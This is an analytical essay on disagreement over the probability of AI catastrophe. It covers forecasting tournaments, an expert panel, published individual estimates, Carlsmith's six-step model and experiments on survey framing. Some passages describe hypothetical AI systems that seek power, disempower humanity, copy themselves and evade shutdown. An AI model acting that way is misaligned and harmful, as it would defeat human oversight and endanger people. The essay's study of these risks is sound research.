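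These figures pool everyone, but the two groups' medians differ by less than one order of magnitude, so that difference can explain little of a spread this wide. The superforecasters' estimates alone ranged over about eleven orders of magnitude. Most of the AI experts gave probabilities between one in a thousand and near certainty, and a couple gave far lower ones. A government that trusted only superforecasters, or only AI experts, would still have to choose among estimates that differ by orders of magnitude.

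Some of this spread makes no practical difference, because neither a one-in-a-million risk nor a one-in-a-hundred-billion risk would justify stopping a major technology. People also probably cannot tell such numbers apart. Karger says there is very little research on how well anyone forecasts events this unlikely, and members of the public changed their answers enormously when the institute asked for odds. The people who answered zero probably meant that the risk was too small to bother with. A literal zero would be unreasonable, because the standard rule for revising probabilities multiplies the old figure by the strength of the new evidence, so no evidence could raise an estimate of zero.

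But participants still disagree considerably at the upper end. Half of those who gave a figure above zero put the risk at 1% or more, and one in twenty put it at 37% or more. Those two risks correspond to 80 million and 3 billion expected deaths. The participants were informed and had spent months in discussion, so their estimates are contested in the sense this report uses.

The institute's confidence intervals can make forecasters seem to agree more than they do, because they show how far a group's median might shift if the organisers had recruited different people of the same kind. A reader of the announcement noticed that, for extinction from all causes by 2100, the upper end of the interval was only twice the lower end for superforecasters, three times for most experts and five times for general existential-risk experts. But a narrow interval is compatible with wide disagreement. If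 400 people in a group of 1,000 answered one in a billion, 200 answered 1% and 400 answered 50%, the median would be 1%. Almost any similar sample would have the same median, so the interval would be extremely narrow even though four-fifths of the group rejected that figure.

### Agreement about where to spend money

Participants agreed much more about priorities than about probabilities. Hadshar reports that the institute asked them to divide an extra $10,000, and then the time of 100 new researchers, among the risks. Both groups gave the largest share to AI. The institute also asked how they would spend $50 billion if nobody was yet working on any of the risks. In the survey after the tournament, superforecasters put nuclear war slightly ahead of AI. Perhaps they had favored AI in the earlier questions because they thought it was short of funds at the time, rather than because they thought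 it was the greatest danger overall.

A state could take this as support for funding AI safety research, since even people who put the probability of extinction at 0.38% wanted more of it. The finding is weaker support for restricting anyone. Karger hopes the two sides might also agree on some rules, such as making AI companies liable for harm, but this is conjecture, and the spending questions did not test it.

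Clancy's study shows how the choice of policy can depend on which group's forecasts one uses. By Clancy's calculation, the forecasts of the tournament's experts imply an annual extinction risk from advanced biotechnology 140 times as high as the superforecasters' do. In one version of the model, the experts' figures imply that faster science does more harm than good if one values the future at more than a hundred years of present welfare. On the superforecasters' figures, one would have to value the future far more highly to reach that conclusion. Karger advises trying both sets of figures and, if the answer changes, being less confident in it. That is sensible for a researcher, but a government still has to decide whether to fund the science.

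### A standing panel

The tournament's forecasts closed on 31 October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT. The institute has since set up the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a three-year monthly survey of AI scientists, people in industry, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters. A panel can show how opinions change as AI does. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that by spring 2026, experts and superforecasters had raised their expectations of AI's impact since the previous summer.

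The panel's first working paper, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), also found that differences between experts made up about half of the total variation in forecasts. The other half was each expert's own uncertainty, so the experts would remain quite unsure about the future of AI even if they settled all their differences. This result covers all the panel's early questions, most of which were not about catastrophe.

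The ninth survey, or Wave 9, did ask about catastrophe. The institute conducted it between 19 May and 10 June 2026 and used the tournament's definition of a catastrophe. Forecasters had to give separate answers for different speeds of progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is no more than a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's answers:

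| AI catastrophe by | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Even under rapid progress, the panel's median for 2100 is slightly below the 12% that AI experts gave in the tournament, whose question did not assume it. Under slow progress, the panel's median is about the same as the superforecasters' 2022 figure. Opinions may have changed in four years, but the panel also draws on a different set of experts, so some of the apparent conflict between experts and superforecasters may reflect whom the organisers recruited in 2022.

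Superforecasters sometimes expect more harm from AI than experts do. When Wave 9 asked for the probability that AI will cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage in a single event by 2050, the median superforecaster said 70% and the median expert 62%. In their written explanations, forecasters disagreed about whether such harm could grow into a catastrophe. Some expected early disasters to prompt governments to impose safeguards, so the forecasters' low estimates of catastrophe partly assume regulation.

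### Separating speed from danger

A conditional forecast, such as one that assumes a particular speed of AI progress, can show what two people disagree about. Suppose Ann and Ben agree that the chance of catastrophe is 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid, and that these are the only two possibilities. Ann thinks rapid progress has a 10% chance, so her overall estimate of catastrophe is 0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 2% = 2.8%. Ben thinks it has a 90% chance, so his is 9.2%. His estimate is more than three times hers only because they disagree about how fast AI will progress. A few more years of watching that progress could settle their dispute.

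If Ann instead thought the risk was 0.01% even with rapid progress, watching the speed of progress would do very little to resolve her disagreement with Ben. They would need evidence about whether people can control powerful AI, which is harder to get.

The tournament provides a rough test of which kind of disagreement is more common. Hadshar reports that a survey at the end had participants assume that by 2070 cheap AI could fully replace human labour or had transformed the world as profoundly. Under this assumption, respondents' median probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1% for superforecasters and from 2% to 6% for AI experts. The experts' median went from about nine times the superforecasters' to six times. When participants instead assumed an extraordinary economic boom, with world output at least 15% above its previous peak, the medians were 1% for superforecasters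 and 3% for experts.

Expectations about speed therefore seem to explain some of the gap, though how much depends on the scenario. The comparison is imperfect because only 23 experts answered and the follow-up questions were about human extinction, without specifying AI as the cause. Still, it suggests that many sceptics would remain sceptical after very powerful AI had arrived.

The panel's conditional forecasts show that experts associate faster AI progress with greater danger, but they do not estimate the effect of a law that slows progress. Progress might be slow because AI turns out to be hard to improve, in which case it might stay relatively weak for decades. A law that slowed AI would not make it any harder to improve, and developers in other countries might carry on. The benefit of slowing AI deliberately could therefore be much smaller than the eight-point difference between the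 10% and 2% forecasts. Since a catastrophe would kill at least 800 million people, a reduction of eight points would save at least 64 million lives in expectation, but a legislator cannot assume that a law would achieve it.

Anyone who wants a single overall figure also needs a probability for each scenario. An early question asked the panel what share of its members would choose "rapid progress" as the best description of the world at the end of 2030. The average answer was 23%, which the Forecasting Research Institute wrongly reported in 2025 as the probability that experts gave the rapid scenario. The average would be 23% if every expert were certain that 23% of the panel would choose "rapid progress", even though nobody would then expect a majority to choose it. It would also be 23% if every expert saw a 23% chance that the whole panel would choose it and a 77% chance that nobody would.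 Readers, including the blogger titotal, pointed out the error, and the institute corrected its report and *Introducing LEAP*, the post that announced the panel. Because the 23% is a prediction of how the panel will vote, a government cannot use it to decide how much weight to give the 10% figure and how much to give the 2%.

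## Estimates published by individuals, and the models behind them

Participants in a survey or tournament all answer the same question, but a researcher who gives a probability in an interview can choose the event and the deadline, or leave both out. Readers may later see only the number. Most of the best-known p(doom) figures come from individuals in this way, so comparing them requires checking what each person said.

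### What each person said

Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, spoke about AI takeover twice in November 2026. Wells (2026) quotes the first talk, a lecture in Toronto, in *Driverless*. Christiano saw a high risk of a takeover within three years, and put the risk at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. He used "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursue goals and decide what happens on Earth, and that people could no more stop them than a private citizen could stop the US military. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die, but he would still call it a takeover if nobody did.

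A week later, in an interview that Patel (2026) published as *Paul Christiano*, he said the next year alone carried "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and significantly more than 10% if developers took no precautions that slowed them down. Constantin (2026) rounded this off in the headline *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. That is a natural reading, although 5% would also fit the quotation. His two statements are consistent, since a constant risk of 21% a year adds up to about 50% over three years, and 21% is significantly more than 10%.

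The most extreme figure is Roman Yampolskiy's. IBTimes UK's *Artificial Intelligence Carries 99.9% Extinction Chance, University Safety Expert Warns* (2026) reports that he puts the chance of AI wiping out humanity within a century at 99.9%. In an earlier interview, the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*, Fridman supplied both the number and the period. He introduced Yampolskiy as someone who puts the risk at 99.99% or higher, then asked how likely superintelligent AI was to destroy civilisation. Yampolskiy asked what period he meant, and Fridman suggested a hundred years. Yampolskiy replied without giving a percentage, arguing that controlling a superintelligence for ever is like building a perpetual motion machine, because the most complex software ever written would have to work first time and then run without a bug for a century or more.

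That argument applies only if somebody builds a superintelligence. In an April 2026 interview transcribed by Singju Post (2026), Yampolskiy advises against building one. Eliezer Yudkowsky's position is also conditional, as the title of his 2025 book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, shows. Someone could accept the book's argument and still have a low p(doom) because they expect governments to forbid superintelligence in time.

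Geoffrey Hinton sees a 10% to 20% chance of AI wiping out humanity over the next few decades. *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that when Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, attacked this figure as unscientific, Hinton answered that he was pointing to a serious risk, not predicting anything specific, and that nobody would board a bus with a 10% chance of crashing. According to *“AI教父”辛顿* (凤凰网, 2026), an article on a Chinese news site, he had told the BBC a month earlier that it would be silly to say 1%. He also said that he used to expect the danger in 30 to 50 years and now thinks it may come within ten. Hinton seems to use the figure to say that the risk is far from negligible, and it would be a mistake to treat the difference between his 10% and somebody else's 5% as a disagreement.

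The same Chinese article wrongly attributes the claim of a more than 10% risk within ten years to Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic. Slashdot's *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'* (2026), which repeats the BBC's story, names the actual source, Evan Hubinger.

In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI in the next hundred years at one in ten, allowing for the likelihood that humanity would respond to the danger. Yoshua Bengio, like Hinton a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2023 that he saw about a 20% chance of a catastrophic outcome. In October 2026 he and Hinton signed a letter asking for an international body to set containment standards for AI models that can hack, a request that doesn't depend on whether the risk is 10% or 20%.

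Yann LeCun, another pioneer of neural networks, has said that AI is less likely to wipe out humanity than an asteroid. Published lists of p(doom) record this as "below 0.01%". That bound is much higher than his comparison implies, since Ord puts the risk from asteroids and comets at about one in a million per century, a hundred times lower. Dina reports that Huang gave a number himself in September 2026, a 0% chance of AI ending the world by 2030 (*Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*, 2026).

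| Person and date | Event | Time limit | Condition | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yampolskiy, 2026 | Extinction | 100 years | None stated | 99.9% |
| Yudkowsky, 2025 | Extinction | None | Somebody builds superintelligence | Near certainty |
| Christiano, November 2026 | Takeover | 3 years | Development at full speed | About 50% |
| Christiano, November 2026 | Takeover | 1 year | None | Nearer 10% than 1% |
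| Bengio, 2023 | Catastrophic outcome | None | None | About 20% |
| Hinton, 2026 | Extinction | "Coming decades" | None | 10% to 20% |
| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe | 100 years | Allows for a human response | 10% |
| LeCun | Extinction | None | None | Less likely than by asteroid |
| Thorstad | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI | 2070 | None | 0.00002% |
| Huang, 2026 | End of the world | 2030 | None | 0% |

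### Which of these figures conflict

The person with the highest estimate isn't necessarily the one most worried about the next year, and a legislator deciding what to do now would care about that year. Lists of estimates are usually sorted by size, which puts Yampolskiy far above Christiano. But Yampolskiy's 99.9% over a century is equivalent to a constant risk of about 6.7% a year, which is lower than the roughly 10% that Christiano gave for the next twelve months. The comparison is inexact, because neither of them thinks the risk is constant, and what Christiano counts as takeover includes outcomes that people survive.

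Some estimates that appear to conflict are compatible. Huang's 0% by 2030 is consistent with Ord's 10% over a century. Ord's figure already allows for people reacting to the danger, while Christiano's figure of about 50% assumes that nobody slows down, so the two could agree about AI and still give different figures.

Other estimates really do conflict. Ord and Yampolskiy both gave figures for about a century, and Ord's event is broader because it includes disasters that leave survivors. If they agreed about AI, Ord's number would be higher, but it is a tenth of Yampolskiy's. Deccan Chronicle's *AI Poses 50% Risk to Humanity by 2030, Researcher Warns* (2026) reports the view of the safety researcher Nikola Jurkovic, which is also hard to reconcile with Huang's 0%. "Risk to humanity" is vaguer than the end of the world, but the two estimates have the same deadline, and no plausible difference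 in definition could explain the gap between 0% and 50%.

### Carlsmith's six steps

Few of these people have published a calculation. The best-known is by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, who released a draft of *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* in April 2021. Carlsmith (2022) breaks one route to disaster into six steps, all of which must happen by 2070. He gives each step a probability that assumes the earlier steps have happened.

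| Step | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that are very capable and can plan and act on their own | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems with safe goals are much harder to build than systems with unsafe goals that still look worth using | 40% | 21% |
| Some of the unsafe systems seek power over people and do great damage | 65% | 14% |
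| They go on to disempower humanity completely | 40% | 5.4% |
| This disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The total is about 5%. In May 2022 Carlsmith added that his estimate had risen to more than 10%. Small changes to the steps can double the total. Adding ten percentage points to each of the first five gives 12%. Someone who has become certain of the first two steps, after watching companies build ever more capable agents, can leave the other four alone and arrive at 10% without changing their opinion about how dangerous such systems are.

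Small disagreements also multiply in the other direction. Suppose a sceptic halves each of Carlsmith's figures, to 32.5%, 40%, 20%, 32.5%, 20% and 47.5%. Two people could differ by this much on any one step without either thinking the other unreasonable. But the overall probability falls by a factor of 64, to 0.08%. Much of the spread in p(doom) could therefore come from ordinary differences of opinion about several questions at once.

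A model like this is more useful to a government than a single probability because it shows which step a policy would affect. A law that made it easier to shut down misbehaving systems, for example, might halve the probability of the fifth step. That would reduce the total risk by about 2.6 percentage points on Carlsmith's original figures but by only 0.04 points on the sceptic's, and it would be much harder to justify forbidding anything for so small a reduction.

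### How the reviewers filled in the steps

Philosophers, forecasters and AI safety researchers reviewed Carlsmith's report and gave their own probabilities for the same steps. Soares arrived at an overall probability of at least 77%, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster of AI progress, at 65%. Thorstad's estimate of one in five million, also from these reviews, is the lowest nonzero individual estimate in the table of public figures.

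Soares's total is nearly four million times Thorstad's. If each of them had used a single probability for all six steps, Soares would have needed about 96% to reach his total and Thorstad about 8%. A gap that large at one step is a serious disagreement but not a bizarre one, and plenty of people differ as much over whether a political party will win an election. Repeated at all six steps, it produces a range almost as wide as the one between Thorstad and Yampolskiy.

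Better definitions would make public p(doom) figures easier to compare, but they would not eliminate the disagreement. The reviewers all used the same cutoff date, written definition of the disaster and list of steps, and their estimates still differed by more than six orders of magnitude.

### Whether multiplying gives the right answer

Multiplying is correct as long as each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened, but people find it hard to estimate probabilities this way. Suppose AI is equally likely to be hard or easy to control. If it is hard, each of three steps towards disaster has an 80% chance, and if it is easy, each has a 10% chance. The average for each step is 45%, and multiplying the three averages gives 9%. The correct answer is 26%. Once the first step has happened, AI is probably hard to control, so the chance of the second step rises to 72%, and if that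 happens too, the chance of the third rises to 79%. A forecaster who treats the steps as unrelated will therefore underestimate the danger.

Steps can also be linked in the opposite way. If power-seeking systems did great damage at Carlsmith's fourth step, frightened governments might clamp down and make the fifth step less likely. A forecaster who overlooked this would set the total probability too high. I think the first kind of link gets more attention, but the arithmetic doesn't make it stronger.

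A chain also covers only the routes to catastrophe that its author included. Carlsmith's covers AI systems that seek power, but people might also use AI to make a pathogen, or gradually hand over control of society to it. The Alignment Newsletter calls his 5% a lower bound for this reason, which assumes that 5% isn't too high for the route he did include.

Soares objected that Carlsmith lists what must go wrong before disaster happens, so every extra step lowers the estimated risk. One could equally list what must go right for humanity to survive, such as developers noticing the danger, finding a method of control, and all adopting it. Six such requirements with a 90% chance each have only a 53% chance of all being met, which leaves a 47% chance of disaster. Both lists are valid in principle, and a careful person should get the same answer from each, so someone who gets 5% from one and 47%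 from the other has assigned inconsistent probabilities.

The number of steps matters for a similar reason. People hesitate to assign 99% to a claim about the future, even one they hardly doubt, and may settle for 80%. Six steps at 80% each multiply to 26%, and twelve to 7%, so an author can lower the estimate by splitting the same argument into more steps. Carlsmith was aware of this problem and included an appendix that restates the argument with fewer premises. He also pointed out that leaving a claim unsplit can hide how many things have to be true at once.

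The opposite worry is that people avoid very small numbers. A sceptic who privately gives three of the steps a 1% chance may write 10% for each, because 1% looks arrogant, and the total will then be a thousand times too high. Both habits pull answers towards the middle of the scale, but the first makes the product too low and the second makes it too high. Which effect is larger depends on the person. Somebody like Soares, who finds most of the steps nearly certain, may underestimate the risk, while somebody like Thorstad may overestimate it. If so, the gap between their actual opinions could be wider than the gap between their published estimates.

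### People who give no number

Many sceptics never give an estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor decline to because they think such numbers should not guide policy. Before Huang said 0%, he had called apocalyptic predictions ungrounded in science. Dina notes that this is a claim about the evidence, not the probability. Days after giving the figure, Huang was again objecting to making such predictions at all. Scribner (2026), in *Enough predictions*, reports that Huang called predictions of doom hurtful.

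Lists of published estimates therefore over-represent worried researchers. Suppose 20 researchers out of 100 put the risk at 20% and the other 80 put it at 0.1%. If half of the worried researchers publish a figure but only one in twenty of the sceptics do, the list will have ten entries of 20% and four of 0.1%. Its median will be 20%, while the median of the whole group is 0.1%. These numbers are invented, but the mechanism is plausible, because someone who thinks a danger is trivial has little reason to spend time estimating it. Nikitas (2026), in *Η Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη θα μας αφανίσει;*, gives the range of published estimates as 0% to more than 95%, but a range doesn't show how common each view is.

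There may be some pressure in the other direction. According to 凤凰网, Coxon, the researcher who left Anthropic, wrote that many executives and senior researchers speak carefully to the press but express fear in private. This is one former employee's account and is difficult to check. Commercial interests also complicate the public statements, since Huang's company sells chips that would go unsold in a slowdown.

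It is reasonable to decline to give a number if one thinks the question has no good answer. But when a sceptic only calls the estimates "unscientific", a government can't tell whether they think the probability is one in a million or simply unknown, and those views might call for different policies. A sceptic could still be informative without giving an overall probability, by naming the step in Carlsmith's chain that they think fails and explaining why. The government could then investigate that step.

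## Experiments on why the estimates differ

Carlsmith's reviewers gave different estimates even though they shared definitions, so something else must explain the disagreement. They may turn beliefs into numbers differently, one side may have evidence that the other lacks, or they may interpret the same evidence differently because their broader outlooks differ. The Forecasting Research Institute has run two experiments that help distinguish between these explanations.

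### Percentages and odds

Alongside the 2022 tournament, the institute surveyed 912 members of the public, all college graduates. When it first asked them for percentages, their median answers fell between those of the superforecasters and the experts. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that this made him wonder whether there had been any point in asking the other two groups.

The institute then contacted the same people again and gave them a list of ten events and their probabilities. For example, a tossed coin has a 1 in 2 chance of landing tails, a person has about a 1 in 300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and a newborn has a 1 in 10 million chance of becoming president of the United States. After reading the list, respondents had to fill in the X in "a 1-in-X chance".

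| Median estimate, by 2100 | As a percentage | As "1 in X", after the examples |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction from any cause | 5% (1 in 20) | 1 in 15 million |
| Extinction from AI | 2% (1 in 50) | 1 in 30 million |

The estimate for AI fell by a factor of 600,000, equivalent to a drop from 160 million expected deaths to about 270, although the list contained no information about AI.

The likely cause is anchoring, the tendency to be drawn towards a number or scale already in view. If you first ask people whether a river is longer than 5,000 kilometres, they usually guess a greater length than if you first mention 500. Most percentages people see in daily life are between 1 and 99, so someone who thinks extinction is very unlikely may pick a small number in that range, such as 2. Odds come up more often with lotteries, where one in several million is an ordinary figure. The institute changed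 the format and added the examples at the same time, so the experiment can't show which mattered more.

The odds don't necessarily show what people really thought. In a later survey, the institute removed the rarest events from the list, and Karger says several respondents chose the rarest one that remained. They may have meant only that extinction was extremely unlikely. The figure of 1 in 15 million is also hard to defend, because it covers every cause of extinction but is less than a tenth of the risk that Ord assigns to asteroids and comets alone.

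When giving percentages, people tend to overestimate rare events and to avoid answers close to 0% or 100%, according to research cited in *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy*. Part of the reason is that someone whose considered opinion is 0.1% can err upwards by many percentage points but downwards by only a tenth of one, so careless answers raise the average, though they affect the median less. *Public opinion about existential risk*, a separate survey of 395 Americans, also found a median of 5% for extinction within a hundred years, and its respondents were fairly confident in their answers. So the figure is easy to reproduce with percentages, but both surveys would have had the same bias.

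*Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) reports that people generally see a risk as smaller when it is given as a percentage than as a frequency such as 1 in 20. A person who wants to express "very unlikely" might therefore give a lower probability when answering in odds than in percentages. This would shift answers in the direction the institute observed, but it could hardly explain a factor of 600,000.

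A relevant example can improve an estimate. During the interview, Karger asked Luisa Rodriguez for the chance that an American dies from a bee or wasp sting, and Rodriguez guessed less than one in a million. Karger then mentioned the figure for lightning, and Rodriguez changed the answer to 1 in 70,000, close to the true figure of about 1 in 50,000. Lightning is a useful guide to stings because both are freak accidents that people have counted, but it is much less useful for estimating the risk from AI.

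### Whether experts are as easily moved

When the interview appeared in September 2024, the institute had not yet tried the odds format on experts or superforecasters. The effect on them might be smaller, because most of the experts already had an opinion when they joined the tournament, and superforecasters are used to expressing beliefs as numbers. But even an effect a hundred times smaller than the public's would divide the AI experts' 3% estimate by 6,000, reducing it to 1 in 200,000.

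The tournament's results make an effect of that size seem unlikely. Both groups gave medians far below 1% for extinction from AI by 2030, so the experts probably didn't choose 3% for 2100 just because the scale seemed to start at 1. This doubt applies more to the AI researchers who answered the AI Impacts survey, because many of them had given the subject little thought.

A government can learn almost nothing from the public's answers about how much risk citizens believe they face, because a pollster could honestly report either 2% or 1 in 30 million. The experts' answers deserve more trust, but researchers should test them too before a legislature relies on the difference between 3% and 0.03%.

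### Two months of organised disagreement

In its second experiment, the institute put the same question to people who disagreed and gave them eight weeks, in April and May 2023, to understand one another. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes this "adversarial collaboration", a project in which opponents try to state each other's positions fairly and to agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds.

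There were 22 participants. The 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had put the probability of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament and had explained their forecasts well. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the field. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, had recommended many of them.

The organisers tried to correct the tournament's faults. The sceptics read a series of essays on the danger, and the organisers arranged three question sessions with specialists. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with a member of the other side, usually with a moderator, and had to summarise that person's opinion. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

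Every participant estimated the probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant either extinction or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, the population stays below one million or world output stays below a trillion dollars a year. A takeover that left most people alive and prosperous would not count.

| | Median at start | Median at end | Range at end |
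|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |

Even this slight convergence owed little to debate. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but three of the six said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take the danger seriously after the release of GPT-4. Another had reconsidered how often other species died out after humans arrived. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates and four lowered them, while a sixth increase only corrected a typing error.

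Rosenberg and colleagues doubt that the two sides misunderstood each other, because each could list the other's main arguments in much the same terms as its supporters. This evidence is good but not conclusive. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's post about the project noticed that the sceptics' summaries left out one of the concerned side's main points, that many things would have to go right for humanity to survive. Soares raised the same point against Carlsmith's six steps, and it could change an estimate considerably. Karger replies to such doubts that critics can always ask for more hours of discussion, and that he has seen no evidence that a thousand hours would have produced agreement.

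The choice of participants also made agreement less likely. The sceptics had kept their low estimates through four months of argument in the tournament, so the organisers had in effect excluded anyone that debate had persuaded.

### What would change their minds

The participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible "cruxes", events whose occurrence would change someone's estimate. The organisers turned the most promising into forecasting questions, nearly all with a deadline of 2030. For each one, participants gave the probability of the event and their estimate of catastrophe if it happened. From these two answers, the organisers worked out the estimate if it did not happen. The medians for some of them were:

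| Event by 2030 | Concerned, if it happens | Concerned, if not | Sceptics, if it happens | Sceptics, if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three of five named safety researchers halve their own estimates | 6% | 32% | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 28% | 17% | 1% | 0.02% |
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 23% | 1% | 0.10% |
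| Two major powers fight a declared war for a year | 40% | 19% | 0.20% | 0.12% |
| Experts agree on a theoretical way to keep AI to its intended goals | 2% | 24% | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| Countries enforce a pause in AI research of six months or more | 9% | 22% | 0.09% | 0.10% |
| The US requires testing before AI systems are deployed | 21% | 21% | 0.10% | 0.10% |

Rosenberg and colleagues ranked the questions by how much each answer would be expected to change a person's estimate, allowing for how likely the event was. Apart from one question with a deadline of 2070, the most informative question for each side was whether people like themselves would change their minds. Participants might simply have been conforming, but Rosenberg and colleagues think it more likely that they expected respected colleagues to change their minds only if surprising evidence had appeared. Either way, the result is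 little help to anyone outside both groups who wants to know what that evidence would be.

The question about evaluators is more useful because somebody can test an AI system for these abilities. It was also one of the best questions for narrowing the disagreement between the two sides. For a typical pair of people, one from each side, learning the answer was expected to reduce the gap between their estimates from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%.

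That figure is an average over possible outcomes, and the sceptics thought there was only a 1% chance that evaluators would find such abilities. It therefore does not mean that evidence explains only 5% of the disagreement. If evaluators did find these abilities, the median sceptic's estimate would rise from 0.10% to 1%. The concerned side's estimate would then be 25 times the sceptics' instead of 250 times, though nearly all of the gap in percentage points would remain.

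Small expected changes are also unavoidable for anyone with a very low estimate. To be consistent, a person's estimate today must equal the average of the estimates they might hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. Someone at 0.1% can therefore give at most a 10% chance to moving to 1%, because a 10% chance of 1% already accounts for the whole 0.1%. Several events together might narrow the gap further, but the organisers didn't ask about combinations.

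The answers about government action do not estimate what a law would achieve, and neither do the expert panel's forecasts for slow and rapid progress. Both medians are the same when forecasters assume compulsory testing, but a government might require testing because AI had already alarmed it. The bad news that prompted the law could then offset the law's benefit in the forecasts.

These conditional estimates also changed with how the organisers asked. They asked the question about evaluators twice, with slightly different wording, and forecasters spent ten minutes on the first answer and about an hour on the second. The sceptics' median estimate of the probability of catastrophe if evaluators found the dangerous abilities was 0.25% in the quick version and 1% in the slow one. So even practised forecasters' estimates can shift by a factor of four, which is much smaller than 600,000 but large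 enough to matter in a cost-benefit calculation.

### Disagreement about when

The two sides agreed about more than their headline figures suggest. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant an 88% chance, that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work. But when asked what year AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, the concerned side gave a median answer of 2045 and the sceptics 2450.

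The sceptics put the chance of at least one of several very bad outcomes from AI within the next thousand years at 30%, and the concerned group put it at 40%. Karger interprets this as strong disagreement about timing. That is probably right, but the question also covered more outcomes, including the loss of half the population and a severe fall in well-being. The longer period and the wider range of outcomes both raise the sceptics' figure, and these answers don't show how much each contributes.

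If the danger is real but centuries away, a state could leave AI alone for now, since later governments will know more, or it could start on precautions that take a long time to develop. Many of the sceptics regarded their own estimates as worryingly high, and one wrote that a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity called for the same policy response as a 25% chance. Someone who believes this can dispute the number without opposing restrictions on AI.

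### Differences of outlook

Rosenberg and colleagues trace much of the remaining disagreement to worldview, meaning assumptions that people bring to many subjects besides AI. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and that societies respond to danger. They distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps and wanted evidence of AI systems doing something dangerous. The concerned participants reasoned from what happened to other large mammals when humans arrived on most continents that a species is in trouble once something much more intelligent appears. They were more willing to accept an argument whose conclusion nobody had yet observed.

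The tournament results offer some support for this explanation. According to Rodriguez and Harris, participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear war and engineered disease, as we would expect if some people think civilisation is more fragile than others do. But Karger points out that the risks may be connected, since better AI could make it easier to design a pathogen. Someone who believed that would give higher estimates for both AI and engineered disease without being pessimistic by temperament.

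A better objection, from readers of the institute's post, is that nobody has shown that the concerned participants trust long arguments about other subjects. They may trust this one because they are attached to its conclusion. Another reader suggested that the difference comes from the positions the two sides have to defend. Someone who expects the future to resemble the past can point to the past, while someone who expects a break with it has to explain why, usually in several steps. On this account, the high estimate would cause the taste for theory, not the other way around.

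A third reader accepted that explanation but thought it did not help the concerned side. Long arguments about the future are usually wrong, the reader argued, and this one's failure to persuade people chosen for their accuracy counts against it. That seems fair, but the sceptics earned their reputation mostly on questions that were settled within a year or two, where assuming slow change usually works well. The same assumption would mislead them if AI did bring a sudden break.

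### An audience at Harvard

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares 2026) was a small test of whether arguments change the views of people who have not already spent months debating. It surveyed an audience at Harvard before and after a March 2026 lecture in which Soares presented the argument from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that AI is dangerous. Soares spoke for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then put counterarguments to him for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions.

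About 180 people attended, and 89 completed both surveys. They chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI will cause extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies develop it largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, but the mean (taking the middle of each range) rose by only about six points, from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people (54) did not change their answer, while 29 raised it and six lowered it.

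Newcomers changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 people who had previously heard a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts could make better use of the counterarguments, but two people are too few to support any explanation. The result for newcomers is more reliable, but it fits two explanations equally well. They may have learned something important, or they may have deferred to a confident speaker because they knew too little to contradict him or her.

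The audience was not typical, since people who go to hear about a book with that title are likely to be worried already. Kestin and Soares acknowledge this, and also that people may feel pressure to agree with a speaker they have just heard. There was no comparison group, and nobody checked whether the change lasted. The answer sheet was also an anchor, because six of its seven ranges lay above 5%. A person who thought the risk was one in a million had to tick the same box as one who thought it was 4%, so the survey could not have detected most of the disagreement between the sceptics and the concerned participants in 2023.

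### How much each cause contributes

Changing how a question is asked can move the answers of people without a settled opinion across almost the whole range of published estimates. This cannot explain the gap between the two sides in the 2023 project, because they answered the same question on the same scale. A shared anchor should, if anything, have brought their answers closer together.

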